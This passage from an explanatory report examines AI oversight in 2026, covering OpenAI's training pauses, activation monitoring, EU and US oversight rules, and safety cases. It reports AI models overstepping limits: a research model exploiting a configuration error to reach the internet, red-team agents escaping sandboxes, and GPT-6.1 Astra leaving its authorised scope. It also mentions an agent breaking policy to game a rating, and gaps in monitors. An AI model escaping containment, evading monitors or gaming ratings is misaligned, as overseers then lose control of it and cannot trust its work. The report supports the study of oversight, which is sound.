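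Developers of the most capable models face the same costs on a different scale. OpenAI's expanded monitoring inspects a model's activations at every token the model produces and passes suspicious cases to AI investigators. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. Anthropic's screening of chats adds about 1%, but its task is narrower and it doesn't have to investigate whole runs.

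### OpenAI's pauses and the model it held back

In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scored attempts) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. The pause followed the Hugging Face incident and early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. During the pause, OpenAI tightened its research environments and extended its monitoring. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, as were many tests and training tasks involving Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had "incurred great cost" in making the changes.

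The stronger controls soon failed. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again suspended training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, though OpenAI did not announce the resumption until 23 October.

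OpenAI used that time to have teams of agents attack its own research systems. According to a company statement in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then repaired the weaknesses they had exploited. It reported that the tests had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. This limited claim does not rule out routes that are difficult, that a monitor would notice or that the tests missed.

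OpenAI's evidence for restarting was about containment and monitoring. The company didn't have to show why models kept looking for a way out, or that they no longer tended to. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 18 November 2026) explains that the company can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm during research, so it restricts what the model can reach. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models with no live internet access. Like the shop's refund limit, this restriction reduces the damage whatever the cause.

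A public release is harder to protect in this way, because customers want an agent that can reach the internet and their own files. Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. In its November post, OpenAI still cited the model as an example of holding back a release when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards. The company also wrote that alignment matters more as a model gains wider access. That may be why it could resume training within days but not release the model, since a team can repair a network faster than it can correct a model's behaviour.

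Nearly all of this comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in looking careful. But the pauses delayed its own products, and METR's pilot gave outsiders some independent view of the monitoring. Together they are good evidence that weaknesses in oversight now limit what a leading developer does in practice.

### What rules and voluntary standards ask for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice abnormal behaviour, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much. These requirements would apply to an agent that hires a shop's staff, but normally not to one that handles its refunds.

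Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The most detailed US federal guidance on agents that exceed their limits is voluntary. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten practices for handling incidents while organisations train or evaluate highly capable agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the practices stage by stage, from preparation to reporting.

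Organisations should prepare for agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". They should monitor the model, the software around it, the machine and the network, and keep all monitors and logs out of the agent's reach. When something goes wrong, they should preserve the evidence, automatically shut down the affected runs and pause similar agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that the shutdown policy should cover cases where a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. Before restarting, organisations should check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

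The agencies call such an event an "SI control incident" (SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI). They define it as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies or controls. The definition excludes actions that an attacker caused by planting text, because those count as instructed.

This makes the definition hard to apply without a diagnosis. The $400 refund might be a control incident if the agent had knowingly broken the refund policy to earn a better rating, but it would not be one if the sender of the kettle complaint had planted an instruction. An organisation with only the payment record couldn't tell which case it was reporting, and even a full trace may not be enough to tell.

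Anthropic and Microsoft both point out, in filings summarised by the Technology Policy Institute, that existing federal rules on security incidents don't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants at the workshop behind that plan warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that they also doubted that isolating one machine would contain an agent with access to many services.

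The Mitiga executive who wrote in TechRadar objects that the practices mainly address the companies training agents and neglect the organisations those agents harm. By his count, about half of roughly 30 incidents disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. He recommends that every organisation log what agents do in its own systems and keep the logs long enough to be useful if a warning arrives late. He has a commercial interest in this advice because his company works in security, but it is supported by the fact that some victims waited months to hear from a developer.

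OpenAI's own proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September), goes further in some respects. It calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

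*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI's guidelines would let people stop a training run. A colleague from outside the training team looks for weaknesses in the argument for the run and writes a dissenting report. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody answers a priority alert in time. After a serious incident, researchers must look for the root cause by experiment, for instance by removing one element of the training to see whether the behaviour disappears, and the company publishes what they find.

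The table compares the main demands with what present tools can do.

| Demand | Who asks for it | What present tools can deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Notice abnormal behaviour during use | EU, US agencies, OpenAI | Often for loops and open overstepping, seldom for mistakes that look like normal work |
| Stop the system in a safe state | EU | Possible if the software finishes or reverses half-done changes; no common pause command across vendors |
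| Reverse the output | EU | Files, databases and held payments, but not a sent e-mail |
| Keep tamper-resistant records of every run | US agencies, OpenAI | Yes, at a cost in storage and privacy |
| Stop or pause runs automatically | US agencies, OpenAI | Yes, within one organisation's own systems |
| Show that new controls would have caught the incident | US agencies | Partly, because a replayed agent may behave differently |
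| Explain why the agent did it | US agencies, OpenAI | Sometimes, and least reliably for a competing aim |

Current tools come closest to meeting the demands for records and automatic stops, which mostly require ordinary engineering, and are furthest from meeting the demand for an explanation. OpenAI's preferred experiments could help, but they require removing part of a large model's training and repeating the rest, which is expensive and which only the developer can do. A shop that rents its model would have to rely on what the developer published.

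None of these demands sets a minimum recall for monitors or a maximum time for stopping an agent. An organisation could follow all ten American practices with a monitor that misses half of its agents' harmful actions. Numerical targets would be hard to defend now because monitors perform so differently on planted and real cases. But without them, two companies can both claim to comply while providing very different levels of protection.

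By November, OpenAI was using safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. It has also asked for shared rules, arguing that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind competitors. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of that proposal, reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each of several capability thresholds. The first check would test how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI has not specified where that threshold should be or what a developer would have to show to pass it.
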